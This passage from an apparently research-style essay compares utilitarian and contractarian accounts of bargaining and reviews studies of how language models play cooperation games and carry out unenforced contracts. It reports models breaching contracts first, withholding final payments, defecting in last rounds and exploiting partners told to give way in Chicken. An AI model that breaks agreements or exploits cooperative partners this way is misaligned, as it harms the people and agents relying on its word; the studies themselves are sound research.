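People's failure to cooperate is more informative. In the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used, a joint-payoff maximiser always cooperates, but about half the participants defected when they played against humans. Virtual bargaining predicts that everyone will defect, so it has difficulty explaining why the other half cooperated.

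Refusals in bargaining are more direct evidence against utilitarianism. People who reject 40 points reduce the total and usually their own payoff. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants in the ultimatum game set minimum acceptable offers well above zero, and slightly higher when ChatGPT made the offer. A contractarian who judges only the choices that remain would accept any positive offer, since the baseline is zero. These responders behave more like contractarians who judge the whole game, including the fairer offer the proposer could have made.

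It is harder to use either theory to explain why people are less generous to machines. If nobody receives a machine's points, utilitarians can ignore them, and contractarians can say that the machine has no interests for an agreement to serve. But people are also less generous when a human receives the points and only the intermediary is a machine. The same person gains or loses whether or not the intermediary is a machine, so neither the total payoff nor the interests at stake can explain the difference.

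Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun designed a game to separate contractualist reasoning from maximising the total and from following moral rules. Their poster *Contractualist Moral Decision Making* (2021) describes a player who can release five more prize tickets only by destroying one that belongs to another player. A utilitarian would destroy it, because the net gain is four tickets. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to destroy other people's property would refuse. A contractualist would ask whether the owner would agree, which might depend on how many of the five new tickets the owner would get.

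*Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* (Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, 2022) reports five online experiments with 3,636 participants. Considerations such as consent and mutual interest strongly affected people's decisions in a game played for real rewards, and also affected their moral judgements in three settings. These results show that people care about more than the total payoff, but not that they always follow a particular bargaining rule.

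*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested such a rule by comparing proposals that had the largest sum of gains with proposals that had the largest product. Participants imagined advising a health department on three proposals that affected three equally large groups. For example, one proposal might save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The first has the larger sum, $203 compared with $153, but the second has a product about 13 times as large.

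When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, they chose the proposal with the largest product in 116 of 216 cases, the one with the largest sum in 37, and the third proposal, which neither rule favoured, in the other 63. Charts that helped participants compare the proposals increased choices of the largest product to between 145 and 165 of 216, even when the chart was designed to make the sums easy to see.

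People also preferred the product to Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off group, and to subtracting a penalty for inequality from the sum, whatever the size of the penalty. The experiment is less conclusive about choices made from raw numbers without charts. Even when the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 choices matched it, not much more than the third expected from guessing.

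The wording of the question may also have favoured the contractarian answer. Moore and colleagues asked which proposal was the "best compromise", and the word "compromise" may prompt people to look for acceptable terms. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

Some earlier experiments are more favourable to utilitarianism. Moore and colleagues cite work by Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and others in which people preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst-off person. This preference counts against Rawls's rule but not against Nash's, under which a large gain for one person can also outweigh a small loss for another. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people took the size of the total into account even when nobody received the machine's share.

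In 1993, Ken Binmore and colleagues compared several bargaining solutions and found it harder to steer people towards the one with the largest sum of gains. Moore and colleagues say this is the only earlier experiment they know of that compared maximising the sum of gains with maximising their product.

The two rules often agree, so people can seem utilitarian in many everyday decisions and contractarian in the rest. The sum and the product disagreed in less than 1 per cent of cases when Moore and colleagues generated proposals with savings of 1, 51 or 101, and in about 17 per cent when savings were chosen at random from 1 to 101. They also disagree about the (150, 10) deal, which has a larger total than (70, 70) but a much smaller product. Moore and colleagues' participants would probably have preferred the equal payoffs, but they were judging for other people and had nothing to lose. A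 player in A's position would have to give up 80 points to act on the same judgement.

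## What happens when the partner is also an AI system

An AI system told to maximise its own payoff may lack the restraint that people often show towards a cooperative partner, and it may be better at predicting the other player's choice. If so, it would be closer than people are to the strategic partner in the theory.

An AI partner can defect without exploiting the other agent's disposition. In the running example, a strategic A presses because it predicts that B will accept, and would share if it predicted a refusal. In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, however, a self-interested partner defects whatever it predicts. A joint-payoff maximiser loses points in both cases, but becoming known for a different policy would help it only against partners whose choice depends on their prediction. To distinguish these two kinds of partner, researchers have to compare what a partner does when it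 expects different kinds of agent.

### Passing and taking in the centipede game

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used a six-turn version of the centipede game. On each turn, a player either passes or ends the game by taking three quarters of a shared fund, leaving the rest to the other player. The fund starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn.

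| Turn on which a player takes | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 (B) | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 (A) | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 4 (B) | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| 5 (A) | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 6 (B) | 60 | 180 | 240 |

If B passes on the last turn, each player gets nothing in the "zero-end" version and half the fund in the "fair-end" version. In either version, a self-interested B takes on that turn. A foresees this and takes on turn 5, preferring 150 points then to 60 on turn 6. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so A takes 30 points on turn 1 and leaves B with 10.

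A joint-payoff maximiser passes whenever it moves in the first five turns, because the total grows even if the partner takes next. If it plays as A against a strategic B that knows how it chooses, B passes until the last turn and then takes 180 points. The agent gets 60, whereas a self-interested agent would have got 30. If the agent plays as B instead, a strategic A takes 150 points on turn 5, and the agent gets 50 instead of 10. The partner gets three quarters of the fund in both cases, but this isn't exploitation, because the agent has no private loss.

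Even a self-interested player could do no better than to commit to passing on those turns, if its partner knew about the commitment. If A planned to take on turn 5, for example, B would take on turn 4 and A would get 40 points instead of 60. The agent gains only because its partner can predict its moves. If B wrongly expected A to take on turn 3, B would take on turn 2 and A would get 20 points.

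Saponara and colleagues tested how language models play this game when a prompt makes them more or less considerate. They used social value orientation, a measure of how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff. It is based on six choices between ways of dividing points. If someone keeps an average of s points and gives the other person an average of o, their orientation is the angle

arctan[(o − 50) / (s − 50)].

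Angles between about −12 and 22 degrees count as individualistic, those between 22 and 57 as cooperative, and larger ones as altruistic. Someone who always chose the option with the largest joint payoff would score about 45 degrees.

The researchers had 56 such profiles from people who had played the centipede game. They put each profile into the prompts of eight language models, including four GPT models, and told the models either to act according to it or to predict what a person with that profile would do. On each turn, they told the model that both players had passed so far, asked for a decision, and recorded the probability the model gave to taking.

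The more prosocial the profile, the less likely the models were to take, except on the last turn of the zero-end game. Passing on that turn destroys the whole fund, and the models took more than 80 per cent of the time, slightly more often with prosocial profiles. A joint-payoff maximiser would also take on that turn but never earlier, whereas the models generally became more likely to take as the fund grew, whatever their profile.

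Without a profile, the models differed widely. Gemma-4-31B and two smaller models almost always took on most turns, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months after GPT-5.1, always took from the third turn onwards. Three of the eight models did badly on a test of the rules, so some of the choices may reflect confusion.

Saponara and colleagues asked the models about each turn separately, so no model played against a live partner who knew its profile. Their experiment shows that a prompt can make a model more willing to pass, but not how a strategic AI partner would respond. Such a partner couldn't rely on asking the model about its values. When the models made the six choices without a profile, their answers didn't predict how they played the centipede game, and they changed with the order of the options and the wording of the task.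 GPT-5.4 appeared self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a person would choose.

### A theorem about keeping contracts

A partner can also exploit an agent by making an agreement and then breaking it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) studies this with ContractSim, a test in which a customer and a supplier negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out, with nobody enforcing it.

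They define three ways to behave once there is a contract. An unconditional complier does the best it can for itself within the terms of the contract, whatever its partner does. An exploiter does whatever gives it the highest payoff against an unconditional complier. A conditional complier keeps to the contract until it sees its partner break it, and then responds as it would to an exploiter.

None of the three maximises the joint payoff. But in a sequential prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0, a joint-payoff maximiser behaves like an unconditional complier, because it cooperates even with a partner who has defected. If the punishment payoff is 60 instead of 30, it behaves like a conditional complier.

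Sajja and Zimmermann prove that conditional compliance is the best plan for a resolute agent, one that sticks to its plan, provided that the partner knows the plan. In their model, the partner moves first and can reject the contract, accept and comply, or accept and exploit the agent. The agent then follows its plan. The table applies this to the same prisoner's dilemma, with 30 points for each player if there is no contract.

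| Agent's plan | What a strategic partner does | Partner's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | Accepts and exploits | 100 | 0 |
| Always defect | Rejects the contract | 30 | 30 |
| Comply only if the partner complies | Accepts and complies | 70 | 70 |

The agent can earn at most 70 points with any plan, and only conditional compliance earns it that much. Its highest payoff, 100 points, would come from breaking a contract that its partner kept, but a partner who foresees the breach will reject the contract, because rejecting it gives the partner 30 points and keeping it gives nothing.

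The proof assumes that both players gain if they keep the contract, and that a partner who keeps it while the agent breaks it ends up worse off than with no contract. It also assumes that the partner gets a lower payoff from exploiting an agent that retaliates than from complying. Sajja and Zimmermann suggest that the partner might know the plan from the agent's past conduct, or because one AI system can simulate another.

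The agent needs resolve mainly to keep the contract after its partner has complied, when breaking it would yield 100 points instead of 70. Retaliating usually takes no resolve, because it is also in the agent's immediate interest. Conditional compliance is therefore easier to sustain than refusing the (120, 35) deal, a step that loses B 5 points.

The theorem does not always apply to small breaches. If a breach by the agent left the partner with 35 points instead of nothing, the partner would still accept the contract, since 35 is more than 30. A resolute agent would then do better by planning the breach. Late breaches are also a problem, because an agent can't retaliate once it has nothing left to withhold. If it foresaw a late breach, it could refuse to sign, but this makes sense only if the breach would leave it worse off than no contract.

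### What conditional compliance saves

To measure how contracts work in practice, Sajja and Zimmermann wrote 180 catering contracts, each lasting 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer delivers in even ones. They first ran the contracts with scripted players. An exploiting caterer delivers nothing, and an exploiting customer never pays. The table shows average results in dollars. The customer's figure is what remains of its $200 budget plus the value it places on the meals, and the caterer's figure is its profit.

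| Agent's role | Complies unconditionally with an exploiter | Complies conditionally with an exploiter | No contract | Conditional compliers on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 55 | 144 | 200 | 344 |
| Caterer | −28 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

Conditional compliance protects the caterer completely, because the first payment is due before it buys any ingredients. The customer still loses about $56, because it has to pay once before it can see whether anything arrives. The customer is in the same position as the first player in the trust game, and no rule for responding to a breach can recover its first payment.

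Retaliation also removes most of the partner's incentive to exploit. An exploiting caterer makes $145 from a customer who complies unconditionally but only $56 from one who complies conditionally. That is still slightly more than the $49 it would make by keeping the contract. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but because of it, the theorem's assumption about retaliation didn't clearly hold for these caterers.

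### Language models that break contracts

Sajja and Zimmermann then had three language models, instructed only to maximise their own utility, play each role against the scripted players. The table shows how often each model broke the contract before its partner did.

| Model and role | Partner complies conditionally | Partner complies unconditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27% | 26% |
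| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 42% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 16% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, caterer | 29% | 32% |

The models broke contracts about as often with a partner who would retaliate as with one who wouldn't. A partner exploiting a known disposition would treat the two very differently. As caterers facing an unconditional complier, the models earned between $44 and $64, while a full exploiter could have earned $145. The two scripted partners behave identically until somebody breaks the contract, so a model could not have distinguished them beforehand unless it was told which one it faced. The people in Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had several rounds in which to learn what type of agent they faced.

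GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour as a customer did involve planning. It typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the meals, which raised its average result to $366, compared with $344 for a conditional complier. It didn't need to know anything about the caterer to do this safely, because by then a caterer of either type had nothing left to withhold.

Most of the customers' breaches seem to have been intentional. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, assisted by another model, classified about 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 per cent of the caterers'. In one example, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped. The models also didn't break contracts less often when the contracts were easier to keep.

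The models protected themselves better than an unconditional complier would. As a caterer whose customer never paid, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing, Gemini lost $11 and Claude lost $20, compared with $28 for an unconditional complier. The models behaved more like conditional compliers who sometimes cheat than like joint-payoff maximisers.

Defection fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent when the researchers told the models either not to break the contract first or that the interaction would be repeated. Sajja and Zimmermann show that repetition can make compliance worthwhile for a self-interested player who values each game at least (T − R)/(T − P) times as much as the one before it. With T = 100, R = 70 and P = 30, that fraction is 3/7.

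When the prompt included both the instruction and the incentives, good behaviour reduced the caterers' profits to well below those of a scripted conditional complier. A person who receives only the caterer's profits may therefore prefer an agent that cheats.

### When two models negotiate

Language models negotiated the contracts directly with each other. Only the customer knew what the meals were worth to it, and only the caterer knew the risks of price rises, spoilage and missing deliveries. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than having no contract, even if both sides conditionally complied.

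These bad terms were concentrated in the environments with the most uncertainty. In one of them, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them found mutually beneficial contracts there, using only its own private information. The caterers often made proposals they couldn't reliably fulfil, so much of the loss seems to come from poor planning. The results don't show that one model predicted the other's generosity and took advantage of it.

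In these negotiations, a joint-payoff maximiser would have to estimate its partner's costs and values as well as its own. It would accept a contract that made it worse off if it believed its partner would gain more than it lost, and it would have to rely partly on the partner's word to judge that gain. Sajja and Zimmermann didn't give any of their negotiators the goal of maximising the joint payoff.

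### Pairing cooperative models with others

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions. In one story, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Each story has the structure of one of six simultaneous games, including the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The researchers had each model choose separately for each side and recorded how often its two choices produced the largest joint payoff.

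They also combined each model's choices with those of the other models. This table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Largest total when paired with itself | Largest total when paired with others | Change in prisoner's dilemmas, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 88% | 67% | −43.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 64% | −32.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65% | 60% | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46% | 49% | +7.5 |
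| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35% | 39% | +2.5 |

The better a model did when paired with itself, the more it lost with other partners, with a correlation of −0.98 across the 15 models. The researchers paired answers the models had already given, and no model knew anything about its partner, so this result doesn't show that models exploited the most cooperative ones.

Much of the pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model cooperates in a share c of prisoner's dilemmas and its partner in a share d, and their choices are independent. Two copies of the model both cooperate in c² of games, while the model and its partner both cooperate in cd. Replacing the copy with the partner therefore changes the rate of mutual cooperation by c(d − c), which is negative whenever the model is more cooperative than its partner. For example, a model that always cooperates goes from 100 per cent mutual cooperation with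 a copy of itself to 50 per cent with a partner that cooperates half the time.

These figures measure lost joint payoffs, but a cooperative model also loses some of its own payoff. In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0, a player gets 30 points less by cooperating than by defecting, whether the partner cooperates or defects. A joint-payoff maximiser therefore gets 30 points less than a self-interested player would against any partner who chooses without predicting its move. Hiding its disposition wouldn't reduce that loss.

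However, mixed pairs reached the largest total about 6 percentage points more often than same-model pairs in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make matching choices but prefer different ones. Two copies of the same model may both choose their own favourite, or both choose the other's, whereas different models are less likely to make the same mistake.

The models' cooperation also depended on how Cobben and colleagues presented the games. Claude 4.5 Opus produced mutual cooperation in 98 per cent of the stories based on the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers showed it only the payoffs, it never did. It can't have been following a fixed rule of maximising the total stated payoff, because that rule would have given the same answer in both versions. A partner who used its responses to the stories to predict its play in the bare games would have been badly wrong.

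### Telling a model that its partner will give way

Cobben and colleagues came closer to testing exploitation when they gave six models extra information about their partners, such as a promise or binding contract from the other side, an offer of payment, or advice from a mediator. *CoopEval*, another benchmark cited in their study, covers four such mechanisms in four games.

In most games, this information helped or did little harm. In Chicken, however, the researchers told both models that the other player would swerve, and many then chose to go straight. Crashes therefore rose from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent with promises and 38 per cent with contracts. A crash requires both players to go straight, so models that believed a contract bound the other player to swerve must have gone straight in at least 38 per cent of their choices.

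This resembles what a strategic partner does to a cooperative agent. In Karpus and colleagues' version of Chicken, going straight against a player who swerves earns 30 points more than swerving but lowers the joint payoff by 20. A joint-payoff maximiser that receives the same information therefore swerves, and loses to any partner who goes straight.

Like the second player in a sequential game, the models were reacting to a move the other player had supposedly committed to. They didn't have to predict how a joint-payoff maximiser would respond to pressure, which A has to do in the running example. The experiment therefore shows that these models sometimes take advantage of cooperation they are told to expect, but it doesn't test whether they would predict a partner's cooperation without being told.

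Across all six games, advice from a mediator raised the share of cases that reached the largest total payoff by 31 percentage points, compared with 3 points for contracts. The mediator recommended the cooperative action to each model without saying what the other would do, so neither model learned anything that made defecting safer. The wording may also have mattered, because the prompts described the mediator as impartial and its advice as good for both sides.

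### Cooperation and bargaining demands

A joint-payoff maximiser cooperates in many prisoner's dilemmas and accepts any division of a fixed sum. A language model may do one without the other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted several rounds. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating.

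In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. With these payoffs, a joint-payoff maximiser would always cooperate. When models bargained with one another, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the sum. Affonso concludes that how much a model cooperates and how hard it bargains are separate traits.

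The separation may not be complete. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative, demanded between 32 and 41 per cent, and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more. But even the lowest demands are far above zero, so a partner who sees a model cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma can't safely assume that it will agree to a deal as lopsided as (120, 10).

In these repeated games, the last round is most like a one-shot game. In ten-round games of cooperation, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round, but only about 57 per cent of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro began at 87 per cent and stayed above 54 per cent until round nine, but never cooperated in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round.

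Gemini 3 Pro's pattern suggests planning. Affonso compares it to a theory in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating to profit from it at the end. But defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so the model didn't need to predict the partner's move to defect. To show that the model was exploiting a cooperative disposition, researchers would have to find that its behaviour in the earlier rounds depended on what it expected from that particular partner.

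A partner that tried to make such predictions would need to keep them up to date. In Affonso's data, cooperation by OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four generations. GPT-5.4, a larger and newer model, cooperated 48 per cent of the time. A partner can therefore predict little from knowing that it faces a GPT or Gemini model unless it also knows the version.

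### Testing for foresight

None of these four studies paired an agent declared to maximise the joint payoff with a strategic AI partner in a one-shot sequential game. Saponara and colleagues used a sequential game without a live partner, and Cobben and colleagues used simultaneous games. ContractSim's contracts last for weeks, and most of Affonso's games are repeated.

The running example could be used as a direct test. A language model would play A, instructed to maximise its own payoff, and a short program would play B, so that B's rule was certain. Some copies of the model would be told that B maximises the joint payoff, others that B refuses any deal that gives it fewer than 30 points, and the rest nothing about B.

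A strategic model would press in the first group and share in the second. In the third, it should press only if it thinks B's chance of accepting is above 4/9. A model that pressed equally often in all three groups would be greedy rather than strategic, and B would gain nothing by announcing a policy of refusal. The difference in how often the model pressed in the first two groups would measure how much its choice depends on B's disposition.

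The experiment could also include a deal that gives A only 65 points, so that A never gains by pressing. If a model still pressed, it would be making a mistake or trying to harm B. With the original deal, each press against the joint-payoff maximiser lowers B's payoff by 60 points and the joint payoff by 10. If the model pressed 80 per cent of the time, B would lose an average of 48 points but the joint payoff would fall by only 8, so an experiment that recorded only joint payoffs would miss most of the harm to B.
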